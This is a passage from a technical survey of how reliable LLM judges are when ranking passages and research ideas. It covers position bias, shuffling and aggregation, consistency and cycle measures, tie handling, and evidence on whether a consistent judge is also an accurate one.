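Frohmann and colleagues measured how much this matters in practice. They trained five versions of the small model Qwen3-4B, each with a different method. They tested these versions on 18 collections of search results, putting the 100 candidate passages for each query in ten random orders. Each version scored the passages from 0 to 3 in groups of 20, and a cutoff fixed in advance for each collection determined which passages to keep.

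The five versions were almost equal in ranking quality, with an NDCG@10 of 0.449 to 0.459. The overlap between the passages a model kept in two orders, measured as the number kept in both divided by the number kept in either, ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. If a model keeps ten passages in each order, an overlap of 0.66 means about eight are the same, and 0.84 means about nine. NDCG@10 doesn't reflect these changes because it depends only on the order of the top ten, while a small change in score can move a passage across the cutoff.

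GPT-5.4 ranked better than any of the five (0.468), but its overlap was only 0.71. It also gave both candidates the same score in nearly half of all pairs, so how ties were broken mattered. In one task, the scores determined which chatbot answer was preferred and which was rejected. Reordering the candidates changed that pair of answers 49% of the time when the software broke ties independently of the input order, and 85% of the time when it left tied answers in their input order. Many standard sorting functions leave ties in input order, so a laboratory that sorts ideas by score should break ties at random or compare the tied ideas directly.

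### Shuffling and combining

In 2023 Raphael Tang and colleagues proposed permutation self-consistency, which has a model rank several shuffled copies of a list, then finds the ranking that disagrees with those results on the fewest pairs in total. Suppose the model's rankings of three shuffles of A, B and D are D-B-A, B-A-D and D-A-B. D ranks above B, B above A, and D above A in two of the three rankings each. The combined ranking is therefore D-B-A, with three disagreements in total.

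A few shuffles may be enough. Qiao and colleagues applied the method to two ranking models and two sets of queries, with up to 20 shuffles, and quality peaked after four to eight shuffles.

Combining rankings can't fix them if they ignore the content of the texts. When Korikov and colleagues asked GPT-4o to order 90 shuffled search results, its NDCG@10 was 0.235, and combining the rankings from 15 shuffles raised it only to 0.263. The original keyword-search order scored 0.506. The model often returned the same position numbers regardless of which passages were in those positions. But GPT-4o reached 0.729 in a test by 沖本 and colleagues, which used shuffled results from the same search benchmark. The model can therefore rank shuffled results well, and the prompt or the software may have caused the low scores in the first study. Because of this, that study's comparison between batched scoring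 and shuffled rankings is weak evidence about the two methods.

The comparison with scoring one passage at a time doesn't have this problem. Korikov and colleagues split the 90 passages into batches, had the judge score each batch, and then reshuffled all the passages before the next round. Each passage's final score was the average over all rounds. These are GPT-4o's results on a private set of legal searches:

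| Passages per prompt | NDCG@10, one round | NDCG@10, 15 rounds | Prompts for 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.449 | 0.468 | 1,350 |
| 30 | 0.438 | 0.513 | 45 |
| 90 | 0.290 | 0.451 | 15 |

Reshuffling changes each passage's position and the other passages in its batch, so it can average out both position bias and choice-set effects. According to the published abstract, scoring one passage at a time was also 15.3 times slower. The gain didn't extend to Claude 3 Sonnet, which did slightly worse on the same searches with 15 rounds of batches of 30 (0.413) than with each passage scored alone 15 times (0.435).

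Averaging also leaves some instability. In the study by Frohmann and colleagues, averaging over ten shuffles raised the overlap of the untrained Qwen3-4B from 0.44 to 0.71, but the best trained version reached 0.84 with a single order.

*Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) uses the budget more selectively. It starts with random batches, then decides which documents to judge again based on the results so far.

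### Training against position bias

Qiao and colleagues trained a ranking model on lists in which each passage appeared in many different positions. They also gave more weight to moves from input position to output position that rarely occur in training. Shuffling the input lowered the new model's average NDCG@10 across the test collections from 0.524 to 0.520, compared with a drop from 0.516 to 0.498 for a comparable model. The new model did worse than competing models when the relevant passage was among the first few in the input, where a bias towards the start helps.

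Frohmann and colleagues trained five versions of their model. The best was trained on each group of passages in two orders, with one penalty for any difference between a passage's two scores and another for errors in the scores themselves. Both penalties are necessary. With only the penalty for differences, the model learned to give consistent scores that were unrelated to relevance.

### Sorting by small groups

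A judge can also rank small groups, and software can then combine the results. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that as the list grew, Llama-3.1-8B favoured early options more strongly, and choosing in stages from small groups outperformed a single long prompt by a wider margin.

*LISTK* (Shin, Chang and Nargesian, 2026) describes several ways to rank a large set of ideas by ranking smaller groups. The simplest is a tournament. With 100 ideas and groups of 20, five calls rank the groups, and these can run at the same time. A sixth call ranks the five winners. The second-best idea must be the runner-up in either the final or the winner's first group, so a seventh call can identify it. Sliding windows take nine calls but return the whole top ten.

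For a longer shortlist, the software can use a few ideas as dividers. It picks four at random and has the judge rank them. It then writes six more prompts, each containing those four and a different 16 of the remaining ideas. After these seven calls, every other idea falls into a band above, below or between the dividers. To find the top ten, the software keeps the bands above the one that contains tenth place and continues sorting only that band.

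The judge may rank the dividers differently in a later prompt. When this happens, the software keeps their original order. This lets the sort continue, but the final ranking doesn't show the inconsistency.

A third method first discards most of the pool by splitting it into random groups and keeping only the best few ideas from each. This can discard strong ideas that land in the same group. If 100 ideas are split into groups of 20 and only the best idea in each group survives, the second-best idea overall has a 19% chance of being grouped with the best and discarded.

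Shin and colleagues tested these methods on 5,183 scientific abstracts. The methods were up to 7.4 times faster than the alternatives, with similar accuracy in most cases, but only with RankZephyr, a model trained specifically for ranking. Small general-purpose models did very badly. Groups of about 20 were fastest, and the methods found fewer of the right abstracts when groups grew beyond 64. Ordering was slightly better in smaller groups, so the researchers re-sorted the top ten with pairwise comparisons, which added at most 4% to the running time.

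### From search results to research ideas

Most of this evidence comes from ranking search results, where the judge can check each passage against a query, but ideas come without one. If the judge therefore rates more ideas as nearly equal, the order of the list and the choice of competing ideas could change the winner more often than in search.

Ideas are also longer than the passages in these experiments. The 90 passages averaged about 270 words each, so the whole prompt was about 24,000 words, as long as twelve research proposals of 2,000 words each. The experiments increased the number of passages and the total length together, so they don't show which one makes judgement worse. Twelve proposals might be as hard to rank as 90 passages, or much easier. Ranking short summaries would avoid the problem, but the summaries could leave out the details that decide whether an idea works.

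Search results usually start in a useful order because a keyword search has already put many relevant passages near the top. A new pool of ideas has no such order, so more of the best ideas may start at the bottom, where a sliding window is most likely to lose them. It is reassuring that 沖本 and colleagues got the best rankings from windows even though the passages started in random order. A laboratory could also score each idea alone first and use those scores to set the starting order.

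Group prompts may be more useful for ideas than these tests suggest, because a model that sees the whole group can spot duplicates. Standard search measures give full credit for two passages that contain the same answer, but a laboratory gains little from funding the same idea twice. The prompt has to ask for a varied shortlist, though, because a model told only to rank by promise should put two copies of a good idea next to each other.

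## Measuring consistency, and what the measurements show

A judge can change its answer between identical runs, change it when the order of the ideas changes, or give answers that contradict one another. The protocol determines which of these can happen, so each protocol needs its own measures.

| Measure | Protocol | What to run | What to calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat-run consistency | All | The same prompt several times | Share of runs that give the most common answer |
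| Order-swap consistency | Pairwise | Every pair in both orders | Share of pairs with the same winner both times |
| Direction of reversals | Pairwise | Every pair in both orders | Share of reversals in which the judge picked whichever idea came first |
| Cycle rate | Pairwise | A round robin | Share of triples in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A |
| Average Kendall's tau | Group | The same list in several random orders | Mean tau over all pairs of rankings |
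| Score-comparison inconsistency | Pointwise against pairwise | Both protocols on the same ideas | Share of pairs in which the idea with the lower score wins |

Randomness lowers order-swap consistency too. If a judge without position bias picks B over D in 80% of runs, two runs disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), whether or not the ideas swap places. Running some pairs twice in the same order shows how much disagreement is random. The direction of the reversals also helps distinguish position bias from randomness. When reversals are random, the judge picks the first idea both times in about half of them. If it did so in 18 of 20 reversals, it has a position bias.

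### Repeating the same prompt

*The Coin Flip Judge?*, from June 2026, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two good chatbot answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of runs went against the judge's most common verdict for that question. The two judges' medians were only 4% and 6%, but each judge had eight questions on which more than 20% of runs went against its usual verdict. The highest rate was 56%, which is possible because the judge could also call a tie.

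A majority vote over several runs reduces this noise. The study drew random subsets of the 50 runs and checked how often their majority matched the verdict of all 50. A single run matched 86.6% of the time, and reaching 95% took 11 runs on average. On the 15 least stable questions, 15 runs reached only 90%, and even 50 weren't enough for 95%. The abstract gives the 15-run figure for these questions without mentioning the lower target. The judge has almost no preference on such pairs, so recording a near-tie makes more sense than adding more runs.

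Switching off random sampling cut the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. This makes verdicts more repeatable but doesn't make the underlying preference any stronger, since a 55–45 preference then produces the same winner every time. Repeating one prompt also doesn't measure how much the verdict depends on the prompt's wording. In the study, rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

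Both judges are small OpenAI models, and OpenAI models also wrote the answers, so a current model or one from another provider may need more or fewer than 11 runs. The study deliberately used answers of similar quality, which makes flips more likely than in a pool with obvious winners. It also randomised their order between runs, so position bias may have caused some of the flips.

### Counting cycles

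Suppose a judge compares every pair among the five example ideas. D beats all the others, E loses to all the others, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. D then has 4 wins, A, B and C have 2 each, and E has none.

The win counts are enough to find the number of cycles. Five ideas make ten triples, and in every triple without a cycle, exactly one idea beats the other two. An idea with w wins beats both others in w(w − 1)/2 triples, which gives 6 for D, 1 each for A, B and C, and 0 for E. These add up to nine, so the tenth triple must be a cycle.

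Kendall's coefficient of consistence compares this number with the largest possible one:

coefficient = 1 − (number of cycles) / (largest possible number of cycles)

For n ideas, the largest possible number of three-way cycles is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. With five ideas the maximum is 5, so one cycle gives a coefficient of 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

That is weaker evidence of consistency than it looks. With five ideas, a judge that tossed a coin for every pair would average a coefficient of 0.5 and would reach 0.8 or more 23% of the time. With fifty ideas, the same judge would average only 0.06, so coefficients from pools of different sizes aren't comparable. The cycle rate is easier to interpret because coin tosses make a quarter of all triples cyclic, on average, whatever the size of the pool.

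### Contradictions that involve ties

A tie may mean only that the judge can't detect a difference between two ideas, not that they are equal. A judge can therefore tie A with B and B with C, but prefer A to C, without being inconsistent. Suppose the strengths of A, B and C are 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and the judge declares a tie whenever the gap is below 0.4. It will give these three verdicts. Unlike a true cycle, which fits no order, they fit the order A, B, C.

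The same pattern appears without a tie option if a laboratory counts a pair as tied when swapping the order reverses the verdict, because a constant position bias reverses only the verdicts on close pairs.

Some contradictions involving ties are harder to excuse. If A beats B and B beats C, the gap between A and C should be larger than either of the other two, so a judge that declares ties only when the gap is below a fixed threshold shouldn't tie A and C. Many studies count all these patterns together, which makes judges look worse than counting only true cycles would.

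### How often verdicts contradict each other

True cycles are rare. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 articles on four criteria, with every pair compared three times. Depending on the judge and criterion, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples of summaries formed cycles.

Yet 33% to 67% of the articles had at least one cycle, partly because each article has many triples. Eight summaries make 56 triples, so a rate of 1% produces about one cycle for every two articles. Fifty ideas make 19,600 triples, and the same rate would produce about 196 cycles. Cycles were also concentrated in a few articles. On the worst one, Mistral Small 3.1 produced 17 cycles, while deciding each comparison by coin toss would produce 14 on average.

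These rates could be too low. The study describes repeated runs but doesn't mention swapping the order of the summaries. If the summaries always appeared in the same sequence, a judge that picked the first one every time would never produce a cycle.

Ties account for most of the contradictions found by Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a chatbot test, and had a judge compare the answers of three models to each instruction. They averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders and called a tie when the result was between 47.5% and 52.5%. They then repeated the count without a tie range. The table shows the share of instructions with a contradiction:

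| The three models | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clearly different | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| One ahead of two similar ones | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Two similar ones ahead of the third | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All similar | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

GPT-4-Turbo contradicted itself most when all three models were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences depended mainly on the position of the answers. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its three comparisons changed when the answers were swapped. Averaging the two orders then left many pairs near 50%, which count as ties. When ties were excluded, it had few cycles. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, may still have ranked the answers consistently.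 A weak judge can therefore have a low cycle rate.

One measure of consistency can also improve while another gets worse. When GPT-4-Turbo wrote out its reasoning first, the number of instructions on which all three comparisons gave the same result when the order was swapped rose from 217 to 301. But the number with a contradiction also rose, from 68 to 153, or from 23 to 47 without ties. Giving it a checklist of criteria instead made almost no difference.

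Rates from different studies are hard to compare because the studies count different things. *TrustJudge* counts sets of four or five answers that contain at least one contradiction. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts every answer that belongs to a loop, a chain of wins and ties that leads from the answer back to itself.

| Source | Judge | What the rate counts | Ties included | Rate |
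|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Kumar | GPT-4o-mini | Triples | No | 1.3–2.6% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Triples | Yes | 4.0–8.4% |
| *TrustJudge* | GPT-4o | Sets of five answers | Yes | 24.3% |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Max | Answers in a loop | Yes | 68.0% |

A set of five contains ten triples, so if contradictions occurred independently, a rate of 24.3% per set would correspond to less than 3% of triples. Yu and colleagues' measure grows even faster. If A beats B and both tie with C, it counts all three answers as part of a loop, although a judge that misses small differences could reasonably give those answers. The range from 1% to 68% therefore reflects differences between the measures more than differences between the judges.

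### When one model wrote all the answers

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a test with 650 questions and six answers to each. For each question, the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders and may call ties. Six different models wrote the answers for the easy version, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six for the hard version.

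Judges were about three times as inconsistent when the answers were close in quality. Even the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, did not keep the same preference in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. The best judges in the 2026 tests by Norman and colleagues changed only about 2% of their verdicts after a swap, but those models were newer, and one answer in each pair was objectively correct. A pool of ideas that one model wrote for one problem is probably more like the hard version of SAGE than like those tests.

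SAGE also counts the smallest number of the 30 verdicts on a question that would have to change to produce a valid ranking, with ties allowed. In Feng and colleagues' tests on complex tasks, people gave conflicting verdicts on 33% of pairs, and their verdicts were 6.5 changes away from a valid ranking. Every conflicting pair needs at least one change, and 33% of 15 pairs is about 5, so most of this count repeats what order-swap consistency already measures.

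### Rankings against a fixed reference

Comparing every candidate with one reference requires few comparisons, but the ranking can depend on the reference. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 chatbots by their win rates against a single model, using each of the 20 as the reference in turn. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 rankings. Across pairs of rankings, an average of 61% of the models had the same rank in both.

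The win rates also weren't fully consistent with each other. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, so both should do equally well against a third model. But GPT-4-Turbo won 72% against Claude 3 Opus, and GPT-4o won 68%. Differences this small can change the order of models with similar scores, and some may be sampling error. When the researchers averaged over all instructions, both orders and two runs per order, they found no true cycles among the 20 models.

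They then replaced the fixed reference with a round robin and a Bradley-Terry fit, and compared both rankings with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes. With a correction for answer length, Kendall's tau rose from 0.821 to 0.863. For 20 models, the number of pairs in the wrong order fell from 17 to 13 out of 190. The round robin also used many more comparisons, so the gain may come partly from the extra data.

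A laboratory that compares fifty ideas with one reference idea could repeat the comparisons with a second reference. If two ideas swap order between the resulting rankings, they are too close for this method to separate.

### When scores and comparisons disagree

*TrustJudge* counts a conflict whenever the scores and the direct comparison give different results. This includes pairs in which the lower-scored item wins the comparison and pairs in which the scores tie but the comparison has a winner. On a five-point scale, conflicts occurred in 28.0% of pairs for GPT-4o and 23.3% for Llama 3.1 70B. Many such conflicts are harmless, since B and D can both deserve a 4 even if D is slightly better.

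Random variation adds to the disagreement between protocols. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points with one judge and 0.36 with the other, on a ten-point scale. The score of a single answer varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.6. With that much noise, each answer must be scored about 22 times before a gap of 0.36 is twice its standard error. A laboratory should therefore average several runs of each protocol before concluding that the protocols disagree.

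Gupta and Kumar suggest using a method called conformal prediction to flag individual scores that may be unreliable. They take texts that people have already scored, measure how far the judge's score is from the human one, and find the distance that covers at least 90% of these errors. For a new text, they form a set of all the scores within that distance of the judge's score. A wide set is meant to signal that the judge's score is unreliable.

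For fluency and factual consistency, the sets covered almost the whole five-point scale, so a user could learn very little from the judge's score. The width of a set is less useful for picking out individual doubtful scores. For a given judge and criterion, every set extends the same distance from the judge's score, so a set is narrower only where it runs off the end of the scale. Over all the data, width correlated at 0.58 with the size of the error. Within single criteria the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.34, so much of the overall correlation comes from differences between criteria.

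### Breaking ties with probabilities

The remedy in *TrustJudge* changes how software reads the judge's answers. For scores, the judge rates on a 100-point scale, and the software takes the mean of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. For comparisons, the software runs each pair in both orders and adds up the probabilities for each outcome.

| Prompt | X wins | Tie | Y wins |
|---|---|---|---|
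| X first | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Y first | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Sum | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

The two verdicts conflict, but X wins when the sums are compared. A variant for comparisons keeps the verdict from whichever order has the lower perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model.

These are the results with the summed probabilities:

| Judge | Score conflicts, before → after | Sets of five with a contradiction, before → after | Correct comparisons, before → after |
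|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% → 29.2% | 54.7% → 17.8% | 72.1% → 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% → 23.8% | 37.0% → 8.5% | 75.7% → 81.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% → 14.9% | 15.2% → 4.4% | 80.4% → 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% → 22.6% | 24.3% → 6.0% | 78.7% → 81.5% |

The contradictions fall sharply because most of them involved ties, and the remedy removes most ties. Accuracy also rises, but a tie counts as wrong whenever the reference has a winner, so breaking those ties at random would raise accuracy too. The study doesn't report results for random tie-breaking, so its figures don't show how much the probabilities improve accuracy beyond that.

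The new method improves scoring mostly by making the scores more consistent. An earlier way of weighting scores by probability had already reduced conflicts for Llama 3.1 70B to 15.8%, less than a percentage point above the new method's rate. The new scores were closer to the reference than the judge's plain scores in only 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the judge and the scale.

### Repairing or discarding verdicts

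Another approach is to accept the judge's verdicts and then remove the cycles. Gupta and Kumar reversed the fewest verdicts needed to leave no cycles. Compared with counting wins, this moved the ranking of the eight summarisation systems closer to the human ranking for one judge and further away for another, and left it unchanged for the other two. Each change amounted to one pair of systems out of 28, so the test was too small to show a benefit or a harm.

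Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, discarded whole sets of comparisons. They took 80 chatbot questions in eight categories and had GPT-5.2 reword each one four times. For each version of a question, a judge compared the answers of 20 models in all 190 pairs, which made one set. The researchers counted the cycles of three and four models in each set, ignoring those made up entirely of ties. In each category they kept the 25 of 50 sets with the fewest cycles, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to random selections of 20 from those.

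This improved accuracy slightly. With GPT-5 as the judge, the average Spearman correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking rose from 0.864 without filtering to 0.888. With the open judge M-Prometheus-14B, it rose from 0.834 to 0.860. Filtering helped in five of the eight categories for each judge, but almost all of GPT-5's net gain came from two categories, writing and extracting information from text. Counting wins without any filter reached 0.870 with GPT-5, about a quarter of the gain, and 0.852 with M-Prometheus-14B, most of the gain.

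Filtering works here because there are many questions, so the ones that confuse the judge can be discarded. A laboratory with one pool of ideas has only one question. It could try several wordings of the judge's instructions and drop those that produce the most cycles, but it can't drop the ideas that are hard to compare, since those are often the ones it needs to decide between.

### Training a judge to be consistent

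Yu and colleagues suspected that judges learn contradictions from their training data. They had Qwen2.5-Max compare answers from 14 models and used its verdicts to train the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Whenever verdicts formed a loop, the researchers ranked the answers in it by their wins and removed the verdicts that contradicted the ranking, about 20% of the data.

Training on the cleaned data reduced the share of test answers in a loop from 64.3% to 50.5%. Removing a random 20% of verdicts instead had little effect, so the reduction depended on which verdicts were removed. But agreement with human preferences rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. Qwen2.5-Max, which had supplied the verdicts, agreed with people slightly more often than the trained model did (68.9%), even though far more of its answers were in loops (68.0%).

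In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained one judge to give consistent results across protocols. They first taught an eight-billion-parameter model to follow rubrics, then trained it to ignore features such as length and position. In the last stage, the model judged the same answers by pointwise scoring and by pairwise comparison, and received a higher reward when the results matched.

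On a test built the same way as the training data, its scores and comparisons agreed in 65.5% of cases, up from 60.6% for the model it started from. The researchers don't report this figure for a version without the last stage, so the improvement may have come from earlier stages.

On a test with human labels, they report 74.5% agreement without the consistency stage and 76.8% with it. Two other tests showed gains of 2.0 and 2.7 points. These gains are better evidence of a real improvement than the cleaned data. They also differ from the result of Whitehouse and colleagues, whose reward for correct verdicts in both orders reduced reversals but didn't make the average verdict more accurate. However, the consistency stage also gave the model more training in judging. Training it for just as long with a reward only for correct verdicts would show whether the consistency reward caused the gains.

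## Whether a consistent judge is an accurate one

Some evidence suggests that order-swap tests show which judge is most accurate, even though they don't require known results. Feng and colleagues compared thirteen models and found correlations of 0.79 to 0.89 between their measures of inconsistency and the models' error rates on two labelled test sets. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight judges and found a correlation of −0.96 between accuracy and the share of verdicts that changed after a swap.

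Both studies included very weak judges. The weakest in the second study, Qwen3-1.7B, was right only 46% of the time, and among judges that varied this much, almost any sign of ability would correlate with accuracy. Both studies also counted errors in individual choices, whereas a laboratory wants an accurate ranking. Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that a judge can make many errors in individual choices and still produce an accurate ranking.

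### Close pairs and distant pairs

The argument starts from the Bradley-Terry model, in which one idea's chance of beating another depends on the gap in their strengths. The log-likelihood of a verdict is the log of the probability that Bradley-Terry gives it. Reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood by the size of the gap, because ln σ(gap) − ln σ(−gap) = gap.

| Pair | Gap | Chance that the stronger idea wins | Log-likelihood if it wins | Log-likelihood if it loses | Difference |
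|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.2 | 55% | −0.60 | −0.80 | 0.2 |
| Distant | 3.0 | 95% | −0.05 | −3.05 | 3.0 |

In the close pair, the weaker idea should win 45% of the time, so a reversal is weak evidence against the judge. In the distant pair, the weaker idea should win only 5% of the time, so a reversal probably means the judge made a mistake.

This explains how surprising a reversal is, but not how much it harms the ranking. Either reversal moves one win from one idea to another, so the harm depends on whether the errors cancel out. Brocai and Becker say that noise on close pairs averages out, while errors on distant pairs tend to push a text's score in one direction.

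Seven ideas are enough to show the difference. Suppose a judge compares all 21 pairs once and gets six of them wrong. The table shows how many wins each idea ends up with:

| True rank of the idea | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The six neighbouring pairs reversed | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The six most distant pairs reversed | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

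If one judge reverses every pair of neighbours, an idea in the middle loses to the one below it but beats the one above, so its total number of wins stays the same. If another judge reverses distant pairs instead, the best idea's total can only fall, because no idea ranks above it. Both judges are right on 15 of 21 pairs, but the first judge's totals leave the ranking almost intact, while the second's no longer rank the ideas at all.

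Brocai and Becker tested this in a simulation. They drew strengths from a normal distribution, generated human verdicts from the Bradley-Terry model, and created judges that all agreed with 60% of those verdicts. The judges differed only in which verdicts they disagreed with. As the disagreements shifted towards pairs that were further apart in strength, the judges' correlation with the true ranking fell sharply. The effect was smaller when the judges chose at random on close pairs instead of actively disagreeing, and it shrank as overall agreement rose.

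Agreement of 60% is low for many tasks but realistic for research ideas. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), 14 judges' agreement with experts on the overall quality of research proposals ranged from 59.5% to 72.6%.

### Six judges and 400 school texts

The experiment used two collections in which people had already rated every text. One was 200 reading passages that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and the other was 200 student essays that raters had marked from 1 to 6. Six small models judged each pair in both orders. These are the results for the reading passages, where "closest" and "most distant" refer to quarters of the pairs, sorted by the gap in the human ratings:

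| Judge | Same verdict after a swap, all pairs | Closest quarter | Most distant quarter | Spearman correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 79% | 70% | 92% | 0.76 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 84% | 73% | 97% | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |

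The two GPT models were about equally consistent on the passages, but mini ranked them significantly better. On the essays, nano was more consistent than mini (79% against 73%), but the two models ranked equally well.

Gemma 3 4B is the extreme case. It kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs when the two texts were swapped, and on the rest it picked whichever text came first. Its ranking was still nearly as good as that of GPT-5.4 nano. Changed verdicts count as ties, so the few pairs with consistent verdicts determined the order, which works only if there are enough of them. In a pool of fifty ideas, a judge with this rate of consistency would give each idea about eleven consistent verdicts, but in a pool of five it would settle only about two of the ten pairs.

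Across the six judges and two collections, overall order-swap consistency correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.56, which was not significant after correcting for testing five measures. The correlation was significant for consistency on the most distant pairs, at 0.90, but not for consistency on the closest pairs, at 0.25.

Twelve data points are too few to show that overall consistency is useless, and they come from only six judges, each used on both collections. In the published figures, overall consistency correlates with ranking accuracy at about 0.37 for the reading passages but 0.83 for the essays, where it would have been a decent guide. Consistency on distant pairs correlates more strongly with accuracy in both collections (0.81 and 0.99).

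The 0.90 consistency on distant pairs is also partly a measure of accuracy, because human ratings determine which pairs count as distant. If a judge's standard for a good text differs from the raters', some of these pairs will be close by the judge's standard, and it will change its verdict on them. Brocai and Becker interpret such reversals as a sign that the judge and the raters apply different concepts. Calculating consistency on distant pairs therefore requires some outside ranking.

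The study also used small models and texts from schools, and it tested only pairwise comparison, so its results may not apply to large models judging technical proposals or to group ranking.

### When only close pairs are left

A laboratory can discard idea E, which flags every answer longer than 200 words, without a careful ranking. Once it has removed such ideas, the rest may all be close in quality, and which one it tests then depends on how the close pairs are judged. In the example of seven ideas, reversing neighbouring pairs barely changed the overall ranking, but it left the best two ideas tied for first.

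Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and tasks get harder. Such pairs need many comparisons. According to *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* (2017), the hardest part of finding the best K items is telling item K from item K + 1, and the number of comparisons needed grows with one over the square of the gap between them. Separating two ideas by two standard errors takes about 20 independent verdicts if the gap is 1, and about 400 if it is 0.2.

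Choosing wrongly between two ideas of nearly equal strength can still matter a lot, because strength measures how reliably evaluators prefer one idea to another, not how valuable each idea is. The weak correlations between scores before and after execution in the study by Si and colleagues suggest that two proposals can look equally promising on paper and lead to very different results.

A correlation measured over a whole collection can overstate how well a judge chooses among similar items. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* had a judge score four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The scores correlated with the reference at 0.47 over all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking the top-scored answer achieved 21% of the improvement over a random pick that perfect selection would have achieved. Much of the overall correlation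 came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. A judge of ideas could likewise recognise promising topics without being able to choose between five ideas on the same topic.

### Errors that repeat

Brocai and Becker's case for tolerating inconsistency depends on errors that average out. A steady preference for confident writing doesn't.

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, measured models' preference for confident writing using 504 conference submissions. Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident and a hesitant version of each paper, with instructions to keep the scientific content the same. Six models then reviewed each version separately. All six favoured the confident version, giving it the higher score 1.3 to 7 times as often as the hesitant one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the strongest preference, would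 have accepted 21% of the papers only in the confident version and 3% only in the hesitant one. Its scores also agreed best with human reviewers' scores, so good average agreement doesn't rule out a large bias.

Most of the effect seems to come from the models penalizing hedging. The hesitant versions had 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals, and all six models scored them below the originals. Only two models scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. Some of the hedging may also have weakened the papers' claims, although automatic checks found the content largely unchanged.

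Judges' preference for longer text looks weaker than it used to be. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of 21 judges, though they used a single prompt and tested only chatbot answers. When judges in *Ideation Arena* chose a winner between two comparable proposals, they picked the longer one 51% to 62% of the time.

A judge can also be wrong about what makes an idea valuable. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) had a model propose 200 ideas using only literature from before June 2023. It then looked for similar papers published over the following 30 months and scored each idea by the citations and venue of its best match. For the 100 ideas developed from retrieved papers, the judge, Qwen3-32B, gave novelty scores that had a correlation of −0.29 with this measure. Each of the judge's scores was an average of three runs, so random variation is an unlikely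 cause. But the measure gives zero to any idea that nobody published, which penalises unusual ideas even if they are good. So the result is better evidence that the judge can't predict what researchers will pursue than that it overrates bad ideas.

Current judges show that the more consistent one can be the less accurate. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five models judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which users had voted, and ranked the nine chatbots that had written them:

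| Judge | Consistent after a swap | Kendall's tau with the users' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.6% | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85.8% | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.0% | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 0.17 |

The least consistent judge had by far the worst ranking, but among the other four, the two most consistent did worse than the other two. Opus and Sonnet ranked the older model Claude Opus 4 fourth, while users ranked it seventh. The users aren't necessarily right, since their votes record what they liked, not what was correct. Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may explain its poor result.

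Collecting more verdicts doesn't remove such differences. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair of chatbots, Opus did not reliably reproduce the users' preference on 8 of 23 pairs. In the study by Yang, Hou and Yang, taking the majority of five votes raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the same mistakes nearly always appeared in all five votes.

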